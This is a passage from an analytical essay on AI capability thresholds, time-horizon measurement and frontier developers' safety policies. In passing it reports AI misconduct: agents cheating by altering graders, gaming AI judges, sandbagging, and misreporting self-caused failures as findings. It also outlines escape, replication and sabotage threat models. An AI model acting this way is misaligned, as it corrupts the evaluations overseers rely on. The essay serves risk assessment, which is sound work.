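3. Repeat this at least a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If a developer has published only an interval for each domain, the assessor can draw the logarithm of each horizon from a normal distribution of matching width. The assessor must then assume how closely the errors in different domains are correlated, and this assumption affects the result a good deal. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half a doubling. The table assumes errors of that size in every domain. The last column uses a threshold of 16 hours in both software engineering and AI research, which is exactly Agent C's horizon in each.

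| Correlation between errors | Error in the geometric mean of eight domains | Reruns in which C passes in both domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 1.3 either way | 25% |
| 0.5 | Factor of 1.7 either way | 33% |
| 1 | Factor of 2 either way | 50% |

Treating correlated errors as independent therefore makes an average look more precise than it is, but makes a comparison between agents look less precise. Agent B's geometric mean is a quarter of a doubling above A's. If the agents' errors were independent, A would come out ahead in 16% of reruns. If both agents took the same tasks and their errors in each domain had a correlation of 0.5, A would come out ahead in only 8%, because an unusually easy set of tasks would help both.

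An indicator fails this check if its interval contains both scores that would call for stronger safeguards and scores that wouldn't. The remedy is usually more tasks in one or two domains, which the assessor can identify by removing the error from each domain in turn and seeing how much the interval shrinks. (The weakest-link rule also needs a correction for its downward bias.)

Resampling can't detect errors that affect every draw alike. METR notes that different conventions for timing people could change a time horizon by more than 25%. Faulty tasks can also cause such errors. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, had six models answer each question 20 times and flagged questions on which the weaker models beat the stronger ones by more than chance would explain. They flagged 48% to 58% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, depending on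 which models they used, but only 4% to 8% of those in a mathematics benchmark. A flag doesn't prove that a question is faulty, since a tempting wrong answer could also mislead the stronger models, but an assessor can use the flags to decide which questions to read first.

### Tests that have become too easy

Intervals widen sharply when an agent starts to solve the hardest tasks in a suite, a problem called saturation. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace METR reported in November 2026. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 failed too few to rule out a very long horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee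 that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. METR has since added harder tasks, but agents whose time horizons double every few months will eventually succeed at nearly all of those too.

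Saturation in a domain matters only if the rule uses the top of that domain's range. For replication, Agent A scores half an hour because it is bad at running a business, so it makes no difference whether its software engineering horizon is 20 or 64 hours. For automating AI research, only the upper end of the range matters, so an assessor should report a saturated score as a lower limit ("at least 5 hours") and treat any threshold above that limit as possibly crossed.

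Tasks that models already solve may still help measure their ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether the way a model solves an easy task reveals how it would do on hard ones. The researchers took tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and looked at how the next half-year's models solved them. A language model compared pairs of transcripts, one from a new model and one from an older model of known ability, and judged which showed more ability. The resulting predictions of how the new models would do on harder tasks had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that gave every new model the older models' average ability. Scoring each transcript on its own worked much less well.

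The judge depended on seeing the models' written reasoning, which many companies don't release. Hiding the reasoning increased the error three- to fourfold in programming, cybersecurity and science. Judgements calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025. This is more worrying for an early warning, because it means the method can fail when a new kind of model appears, which is when a warning would be most useful. I would use the method to decide which models need harder tests, but not to declare a model safe.

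### Changing the choices behind the number

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats every choice in building an index as a source of uncertainty. These choices include which indicators to use, how to fill in missing data, what scale to use, and how to weight and combine the results. The handbook recommends varying the choices together, because their effects can interact, and then finding which one accounts for most of the variation in the index.

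Suppose a developer reports the geometric mean of all eight domains and issues a warning when it reaches 8 hours. Agent C scores highest, at 9.5 hours, followed by B and then A. The table shows how often three conclusions still hold if the assessor drops one domain, draws the weights at random (with every set that adds up to 100% equally likely), or replaces the geometric mean with the minimum, the harmonic mean or the arithmetic mean.

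| Change | C reaches 8 h | C ahead of B | B ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one domain | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8, and 1 tie |
| Random weights | 72% | 88% | 63% |
| Different rule | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Dropping domains never removes the warning about C, but two of the three other rules do, because they give much more influence to C's 15-minute horizon for dealing with people. The verdict on C therefore depends on whether strength in other domains can make up for that weakness, and more testing of C's programming won't settle that question. B's lead over A is fragile under all three kinds of change, so an assessor should treat the two as tied.

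These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on which formulas are tested. A developer could make any verdict look robust by testing it against dozens of near-identical formulas, or fragile by including absurd ones. The assessor should fix the list of alternatives in advance and leave out any that are inconsistent with the threat model. For instance, if skill with people is essential, the list should exclude the arithmetic mean, because it lets high scores in other domains offset a low score in that one.

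Most published comparisons will look more stable than this one, because agents that are good in one domain tend to be good in others. Suppose every pair of domains had a correlation of r across a large group of agents. The average of any four domains would then correlate with the average of the other four at 4r/(1 + 3r). This is 0.63 when r = 0.3 and 0.94 when r = 0.8, so in the second case two indicators with no domains in common would rank the agents very similarly.

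High agreement across many ordinary agents is therefore weak evidence that an indicator will be right about an unusual one. A specialist like A, or an agent with one severe weakness like C, may be the only case in fifty where the choice of rule matters, and that one case would barely affect a correlation calculated over all fifty. The assessor should run the sensitivity tests separately on each agent near a threshold, starting with those whose horizons differ most between domains.

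### Agreement with real work

A precise and stable indicator may still measure the wrong thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, repeats several differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR had already listed. The tasks are scored automatically, don't involve other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them rarely carry a heavy penalty. These differences probably matter even more for replication than for office work, since an escaped system would have to deal with other people, stay within a budget and avoid mistakes that revealed it.

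The best available check is how agents do on work that people have delegated to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes for March and about 2.2 hours for October. METR's figure for the best public models in November was 27 hours, roughly 12 times the October figure. The comparison is rough because each curve has only two points, but the gap is too large to be explained by errors in the fit.

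The rates also varied widely by type of work. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two rates that supplement OpenAI's own summary: 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

| Kind of research work at OpenAI | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
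| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for the broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) are closer together, at 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. An indicator with a single "AI research" domain could hide the difference between 79% and 25%. If a threat requires all these kinds of work, the lower figure is the relevant one.

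Success rates from real work also have problems. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned what agents are good at. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that an AI classifier judged success and that the results left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of its successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

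In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam estimates that the real horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted.

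Part of the gap is a difference in units. METR's times come from skilled people who don't know the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, the remaining gap is only a factor of three or four. Even a factor of 33 is five doublings, which would only delay the danger by about 18 months at METR's recent pace. Naam's claim about growth is more important, and the OpenAI figures give it some support. They rose from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, which is one doubling every five months, compared with one every 3.6 months for METR's tasks. If both rates continued, the gap would nearly double every year.

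Other evidence suggests that performance on real work does not always lag. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The figure rose to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, and to 41.3% by 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Some of the gain came from better harnesses. These projects are real, but each comes with a complete brief and all the files, and there is no client to talk to. Tasks inside a company often depend on things nobody has written down, which may explain why agents do worse there.

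AI can have a large effect on research even when its horizon on real work is short. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, though that figure is probably too high. But people who check and redirect agents can benefit greatly from them long before the agents can work alone, so an assessor of the AI research threat should look at productivity as well as autonomy.

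Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria that a human employee's work would have to meet, and that their work on every task would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a second round in November met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index.

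That last result is a failure on this check. A constant gap between test scores and real work does little harm, because the developer can lower the threshold to allow for it. But no fixed correction will work if the gap differs between models with the same score or grows over time.

An assessor who can't observe an agent at work inside a company could borrow the method in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI's work. Still, unlike most benchmarks, the method tests open-ended judgement on questions whose answers the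 agent can't have seen.

An agent's poor results on real work are reassuring only if the same failings would also stop it from carrying out a threat. Epoch AI would reject a cluttered chart, for example, but for most autonomy threats, barely adequate work is enough.

### Whether the agent showed its full ability

The remaining danger is that an agent could do better than its results suggest, most often because nobody put enough work into its harness. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which tested the same models in several harnesses on personal tasks such as handling email and bills. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another. One Meta model scored 56% in the first harness and 38.1% in the second. If those tasks had the slope typical of software tasks, that gap would mean a 2.3-fold difference in the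 model's time horizon.

A developer should test each domain in several harnesses and use the best result. Because that result is partly luck, the developer should then retest the winning harness on fresh tasks. Reading the transcripts of failed attempts also helps, because an agent may have failed for a reason an attacker could fix in an afternoon, such as being unable to open a file or running out of steps. The score fails the check if it keeps rising with each extra week of work on the harness.

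Cheating has the opposite effect, because it can let an agent pass a test without having the ability being tested. The agent might find the answer online or alter the program that marks its work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

An agent's measured time horizon depends on how the assessor counts such attempts. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 four-hour tasks, three of them by cheating. Its time horizon is 4 hours if the three count as passes, 2.6 hours if the assessor leaves them out, and 2 hours if they count as failures. Leaving them out is usually fairest, since nobody knows whether the agent could have solved those tasks honestly, but the developer should publish all three figures. A successful attempt to fool the grader is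 also evidence of a skill relevant to the sabotage threat.

An agent may also do worse than it can without admitting it. Mowshowitz also warns of this behaviour, known as sandbagging, in GPT-6.2 Astra.

One check is to give an agent the same tasks with different stated purposes. Suppose the agent passes 60% of programming tasks when told they are for improving AI capabilities, but only 45% when told they are for safety research. At the usual slope for software, a drop of that size would halve its time horizon, and the assessor shouldn't trust the lower score. Finding no gap is less informative, because an agent that recognized the tasks as a test under both descriptions could hold back equally in each.

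The weakest-link rule is the most vulnerable to this problem. An agent that deliberately did badly in just one required domain would lower the whole score, while the geometric mean of eight domains would fall by only an eighth as many doublings. A profile like Agent C's, with one very low score and seven high ones, should prompt a closer look. The weakness may be real, the harness for conversations may be poor, or the agent may be holding back. Until the assessor finds out which, they should treat dealing with people as an untested domain.

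## Writing the indicator into a capability threshold

An indicator changes what a developer does only if the developer has committed in advance to act when it reaches a particular value. Safety frameworks contain such commitments, and most of these already include a rule for combining scores, though it is usually implicit. For example, "a wide range of tasks" implies a count, and "aggregate capabilities" implies an average. Anthropic has rewritten its autonomy threshold several times since 2023, and the rule has changed with the wording.

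### From a list of tasks to a rate of progress

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised stricter security once a model passed at least 50% of a set of autonomy tasks. Each task would take an expert 2 to 8 hours, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Anthropic gave five placeholder tasks:

- setting up a fake copy of its own service to steal customers' access keys
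- writing a simple worm
- training a hidden behaviour into an open model
- breaking into a database
- adding a feature to a piece of web software

This counting rule requires at least three passes out of five. As in RepliBench, allowing ten attempts sets a low bar, because a success rate of about 7% would be enough if the attempts were independent. With the slope typical of software tasks, a model with a 50% time horizon of 11 minutes has that success rate on a four-hour task. Real attempts aren't independent, so the required horizon would be longer, but it could still be far below the 2 to 8 hours in the wording. Anthropic set the bar low on purpose, reasoning that a developer could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

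The threat was autonomous replication, but all five tasks involved programming or hacking. Anthropic gave the model a funded cloud account where it needed one, because the tasks weren't meant to test whether a model could get past checks designed to stop bots. Agent A would pass easily, even though it can hardly run a business.

The second version, in October 2024, instead set a checkpoint at "a wide range" of 2-to-8-hour software tasks. This is still a count, but it doesn't specify a number of tasks or a pass mark. In March 2025, Anthropic split its separate threshold for AI research into the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work and a dramatic acceleration in AI development, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). "Fully automate" implies a weakest-link rule, since an AI system that can do nine-tenths of a job hasn't fully automated it.

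The entry-level test soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Other developers could likewise take some of the precautions when tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold.

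Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November. Either of two conditions is enough to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

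| Wording | Implied rule |
|---|---|
| Half of a set of autonomy tasks (2023) | Count, with one success in ten as the cutoff |
| "A wide range" of software tasks (2024) | Count, with no number stated |
| Fully automate entry-level research work (2025) | Weakest link across the parts of one job |
| Replace the whole research staff (2026) | Weakest link across many jobs |
| Double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities (2026) | Average, followed by a comparison of trends |

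Agents A, B and C would all meet the first two. Agent C might fail the third and fourth if researchers' jobs include persuading colleagues. None of the agents has a score on the last one, because it compares successive models.

Version 3.4 also has a sabotage threshold, which covers only AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on how people use the system, so capability scores can't measure them. A developer therefore has to keep a record of deployments alongside its test results.

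Replication, the subject of the 2023 threshold, no longer has one of its own.

### Comparing slopes

Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026 partly to make this clear. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year brings two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling research effort may not achieve that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had the same effect as quadrupling the hours its technical staff worked. Even if they had, that wouldn't show that the threshold had been crossed.

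Anthropic tracks the rate with its own version of the Epoch index. The test compares two trends:

1. Plot each leading model's index score against its date.
2. Choose a date when the pace may have changed, and fit one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled.

For example, suppose the index rose by 15 points in the 18 months before the chosen date and by 19 points in the 12 months after it. The slopes are 10 and 19 points a year, and the ratio is 1.9. If the latest model had scored two points higher, the ratio would be 2.1, so one model's score can determine whether the threshold is met.

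The measured speed-up also depends on the date chosen for the change. Suppose progress runs at 10 points a year for a year and then at 20. An analyst who dates the change six months too late finds 20 points of progress in the first 18 months, or 13.3 a year, so the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one comes out at 1.5 instead of 2.

A single jump can also look like a faster trend. If the index gains its usual 10 points in a year plus 9 from one unusually good model, the ratio is again 1.9, although the following year may bring only 10 points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the faster progress was a single jump at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. A one-off jump wouldn't meet the policy's requirement that the trend seem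 likely to lead to greater acceleration.

The ratio also assumes that an index point represents the same amount of real progress anywhere on the scale, which Lewis questions. If a point in the later period represented 10% less real progress than one in the earlier period, a ratio of 1.9 would really be 1.7.

Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup rose over the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 or more in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR, which included unreleased models, estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

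That interval includes 2, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on the confidence level required, which the policy doesn't set. If the whole interval has to be above 2, Anthropic was well short. If only the best estimate has to reach 2, it was just short. If it's enough for any part of the interval to reach 2, Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Assuming the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2.

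### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's next report came out in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position was that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated that the private version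 of the report implied a speedup of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR published its own estimate the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks with internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. That estimate would satisfy the policy's condition on causes, which requires only that automation plausibly made a substantial contribution.

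METR also gave reasons why the ratio could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy requires double the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models, so a slow baseline would make the threshold look closer than it is. But more automation could push the pace above METR's estimate.

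Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling the question. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

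After reading the assessment and the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, the company announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that this model didn't meet the threshold.

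Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's trend. But the policy also uses the threshold to define a "highly capable" model, and some of Anthropic's obligations depend on that definition. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. If the trend has crossed the threshold but no current model has, it isn't clear when that obligation begins. A developer can avoid this problem by applying the test and the response to the same thing, either a model or the company's research as a whole.

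Acting on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark trends only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. A developer who uses forecasts in a threshold should give them to an outside reviewer before the results come in, so the reviewer can check them later.

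### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

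OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps researchers, a measure Anthropic deliberately avoids. The second route to Critical is a slope test like Anthropic's, but with a ratio of 5 instead of 2. A company that had sped up 1.9-fold would be just below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. That version of OpenAI's framework had no thresholds for long-range autonomy or self-replication, which OpenAI listed as areas for further research.

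Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, also separates acceleration from automation. Its first level for acceleration is a substantial increase in the pace of AI progress, such as a doubling. Its level for automation is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. This is a demanding weakest-link rule, because a model that can't automate one team's work stays below the level. For loss of control, the threshold is enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out a model undermining human control. Both abilities are required, and neither has a natural time horizon.

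The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the developers who sign it to assess four risks, including loss of control. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one tier that its model has not reached. Developers must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier and allow a safety margin. The Code therefore requires something like an alarm level but doesn't prescribe a rule for combining scores, so two developers could comply while using rules that rank the same models in opposite orders.

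Companies revise these documents often, so anyone borrowing the wording should look for newer versions first.

### Drafting a threshold

None of these provisions covers everything an outsider would need to repeat the decision. The list below covers what they would need for self-sustaining replication, using an invented threshold of 40 hours.

1. **Threat.** An AI system sustains and copies itself outside the developer's control.
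2. **Domains.** Software engineering, cyber operations, running a business, and either computer use or dealing with people. The developer names the version of each test suite and the tools and helper models the agent may use.
3. **Rule.** The score is the lowest time horizon among the required domains, using the higher of computer use and dealing with people.
4. **Success rate and confidence.** Horizons are at 50% success. The threshold counts as reached if the upper end of the score's 90% confidence interval is at least 40 hours.
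5. **Alarm level.** Preparation starts when the best estimate of the score reaches 7 hours.
6. **Response.** At the alarm level, the developer funds the missing safeguards and publishes a completion date. At the threshold, it stops training and deploying more capable models until an outside reviewer confirms that the safeguards work.
7. **Changes.** The board must approve any change to the tests. The developer scores at least one model on both the old tests and the new ones, and publishes both results.

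Agents A, B and C score 0.5, 4 and 16 hours on this rule, as before, so only C is above the alarm level.

The confidence requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, a best estimate of about 23 hours already reaches the threshold, because the interval then extends to 40 hours. More precise tests would let the developer get closer to 40 hours before having to stop, which gives it a useful incentive to pay for them.

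Anthropic's policy has changed most in how it responds when a model reaches a threshold. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would pause training if a model triggered the tests before the required security was ready. If a model was found to have already passed the next danger level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Version 3.4 instead lists plans for the automated-research threshold, including ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the corresponding commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap, and Anthropic calls those goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

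Some of this work was under way or finished before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. Early preparation is good, but it meant that reaching the threshold changed less than the word "threshold" suggests. A drafter can test a proposed response by asking what the developer would do the day after reaching the threshold that it wasn't already doing.

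The rule for changing the tests deserves as much care as the score. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic considered the new tasks better and may well have been right, but a developer that can replace its tests this freely faces the temptation METR's protocol warned of. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. But the policy doesn't specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so Anthropic can change those tests without changing the policy.

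### How far below the threshold to put the alarm

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a distance that can be calculated.

The alarm level has to be far enough below the threshold to allow for two delays. A model might pass the alarm level the day after a test, so the developer wouldn't find out until the next one. The developer then needs time to build the safeguards. With tests every 3 months and 6 months of preparation, the delays can total 9 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is 9 / 3.6 = 2.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7. For a threshold of 40 hours, the alarm therefore has to be set at 40 / 5.7 ≈ 7 hours.

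The table shows how the alarm level for a 40-hour threshold depends on the pace of progress and the preparation time if tests are run every 3 months.

| Horizons double every | 3 months to prepare | 6 months to prepare | 12 months to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 22 h | 16 h | 9 h |
| 3.6 months | 13 h | 7 h | 2.2 h |
| 2.4 months | 7 h | 3 h | 0.5 h |

The seven-month row uses METR's original estimate for software. A developer that calculated its alarm level from that estimate and never updated it would now start preparing at 16 hours, when it should start at 7. Agent C is already at 16 hours and, at the current pace, would reach 40 hours in less than five months, too soon to complete six months of preparation. Agent B, at 4 hours, would reach the 7-hour alarm in about three months.

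These alarm levels assume exact measurements. With errors of half a doubling, the developer has to lower the alarm by another 0.8 doublings, to about 4 hours, to have a 95% chance of catching a model whose true horizon is 7 hours. Agent B would then be right at the alarm level. The lower alarm would also go off half the time for a model whose true horizon is 4 hours and that could have waited three months.

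A developer needs a much smaller margin if it promises to stop training more capable models as soon as the alarm goes off. Capability then doesn't grow while the developer builds safeguards, so the margin has to cover only the 3 months between tests, and the alarm could be at 22 hours. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. It also called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and set a target of a sixfold safety buffer. A developer that drops the promise to pause should move its alarm from 22 hours to 7, because it has to build safeguards while its models keep improving.

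Even the simpler margin was hard to establish. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict any buffer with its techniques. It also lengthened the interval between tests from 3 to 6 months to avoid rushed work. At today's pace, the longer interval alone would lower the alarm in the example from 7 hours to 4.

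Capabilities also rise in jumps, with each new model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a test every three months could have missed one of them. The developer should test at fixed intervals and also before it deploys any substantially stronger model, including inside the company.

The calculation also depends on which domain's doubling time is used. Under a weakest-link rule, the limiting domain determines how fast the score grows, and it may improve more slowly than the software domain. But a better harness, or a second model that fills the gap, could suddenly remove that limit. Unless the developer has measured the limiting domain's trend, it is safer to use the doubling time of the fastest-improving domain.

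### Fixed numbers or judgement

A fixed number makes it easier to commit in advance, but Anthropic now believes it can't predict which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore relies on written arguments. Its experience supports the point about tests. The 2023 tasks were out of date within about a year, so a developer tied to them would have been committed to measuring the wrong thing. By early 2026, Anthropic's tests could hardly rule out that a model had reached the entry-level research threshold.

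Competition was the other reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger and reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is an argument against a unilateral pause, whatever triggers it. A company could keep a numerical threshold without the pause, or have a panel of experts decide when the pause applies.

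The critics' main concern is trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes later agreements between companies and with governments harder. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly. A published number would have made the broken promises easier to see but wouldn't have prevented them, since a company can withdraw a number as easily as a commitment in words.

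The quality of a judgement depends on the person judging and the evidence they can see. METR rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, so outside review can work. In the autumn, METR had far more access but couldn't show the public most of what it relied on. Version 3.4 asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, which is over a quarter of a doubling time at the current pace.

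A fixed number works best for the alarm, because a false alarm leads only to some early preparation and the developer shouldn't be able to argue its way out of it. The decision at the threshold needs judgement, because it has much larger consequences and depends on safeguards, access and the agent's inclinations as well as its abilities. But the number can still determine who has to make the case. The developer may continue as normal below the threshold, but once above it must stop unless it persuades a reviewer whom it can't dismiss.

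### One threshold or several

If a single threshold were set at 8 hours for the geometric mean of all eight domains, Agent C would cross it but Agent A, the most worrying of the three for automated AI research, would not. With separate 40-hour thresholds for the two threats, Agent A would cross the one for AI research and no agent would cross the one for replication.

Separate thresholds also let the developer match its response to the capability. If an agent can automate research, the developer needs detailed records of its own work and a check on the pace of development. If an agent can replicate, the priorities are protecting the weights and working with cloud providers to detect stolen copies. The developer couldn't tell from a single combined threshold which of these measures to prioritize.

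The drawback is that each threshold needs its own tests, alarm level and maintainer, and more alarms mean more false ones. However, many domains are relevant to more than one threat, so a developer that has measured the eight domains once can calculate several scores from the same results. Domains that only one threat requires, such as stealth, add the most work. Anthropic has limited its work in a similar way. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and dangerous enough to speed up all the other threats.
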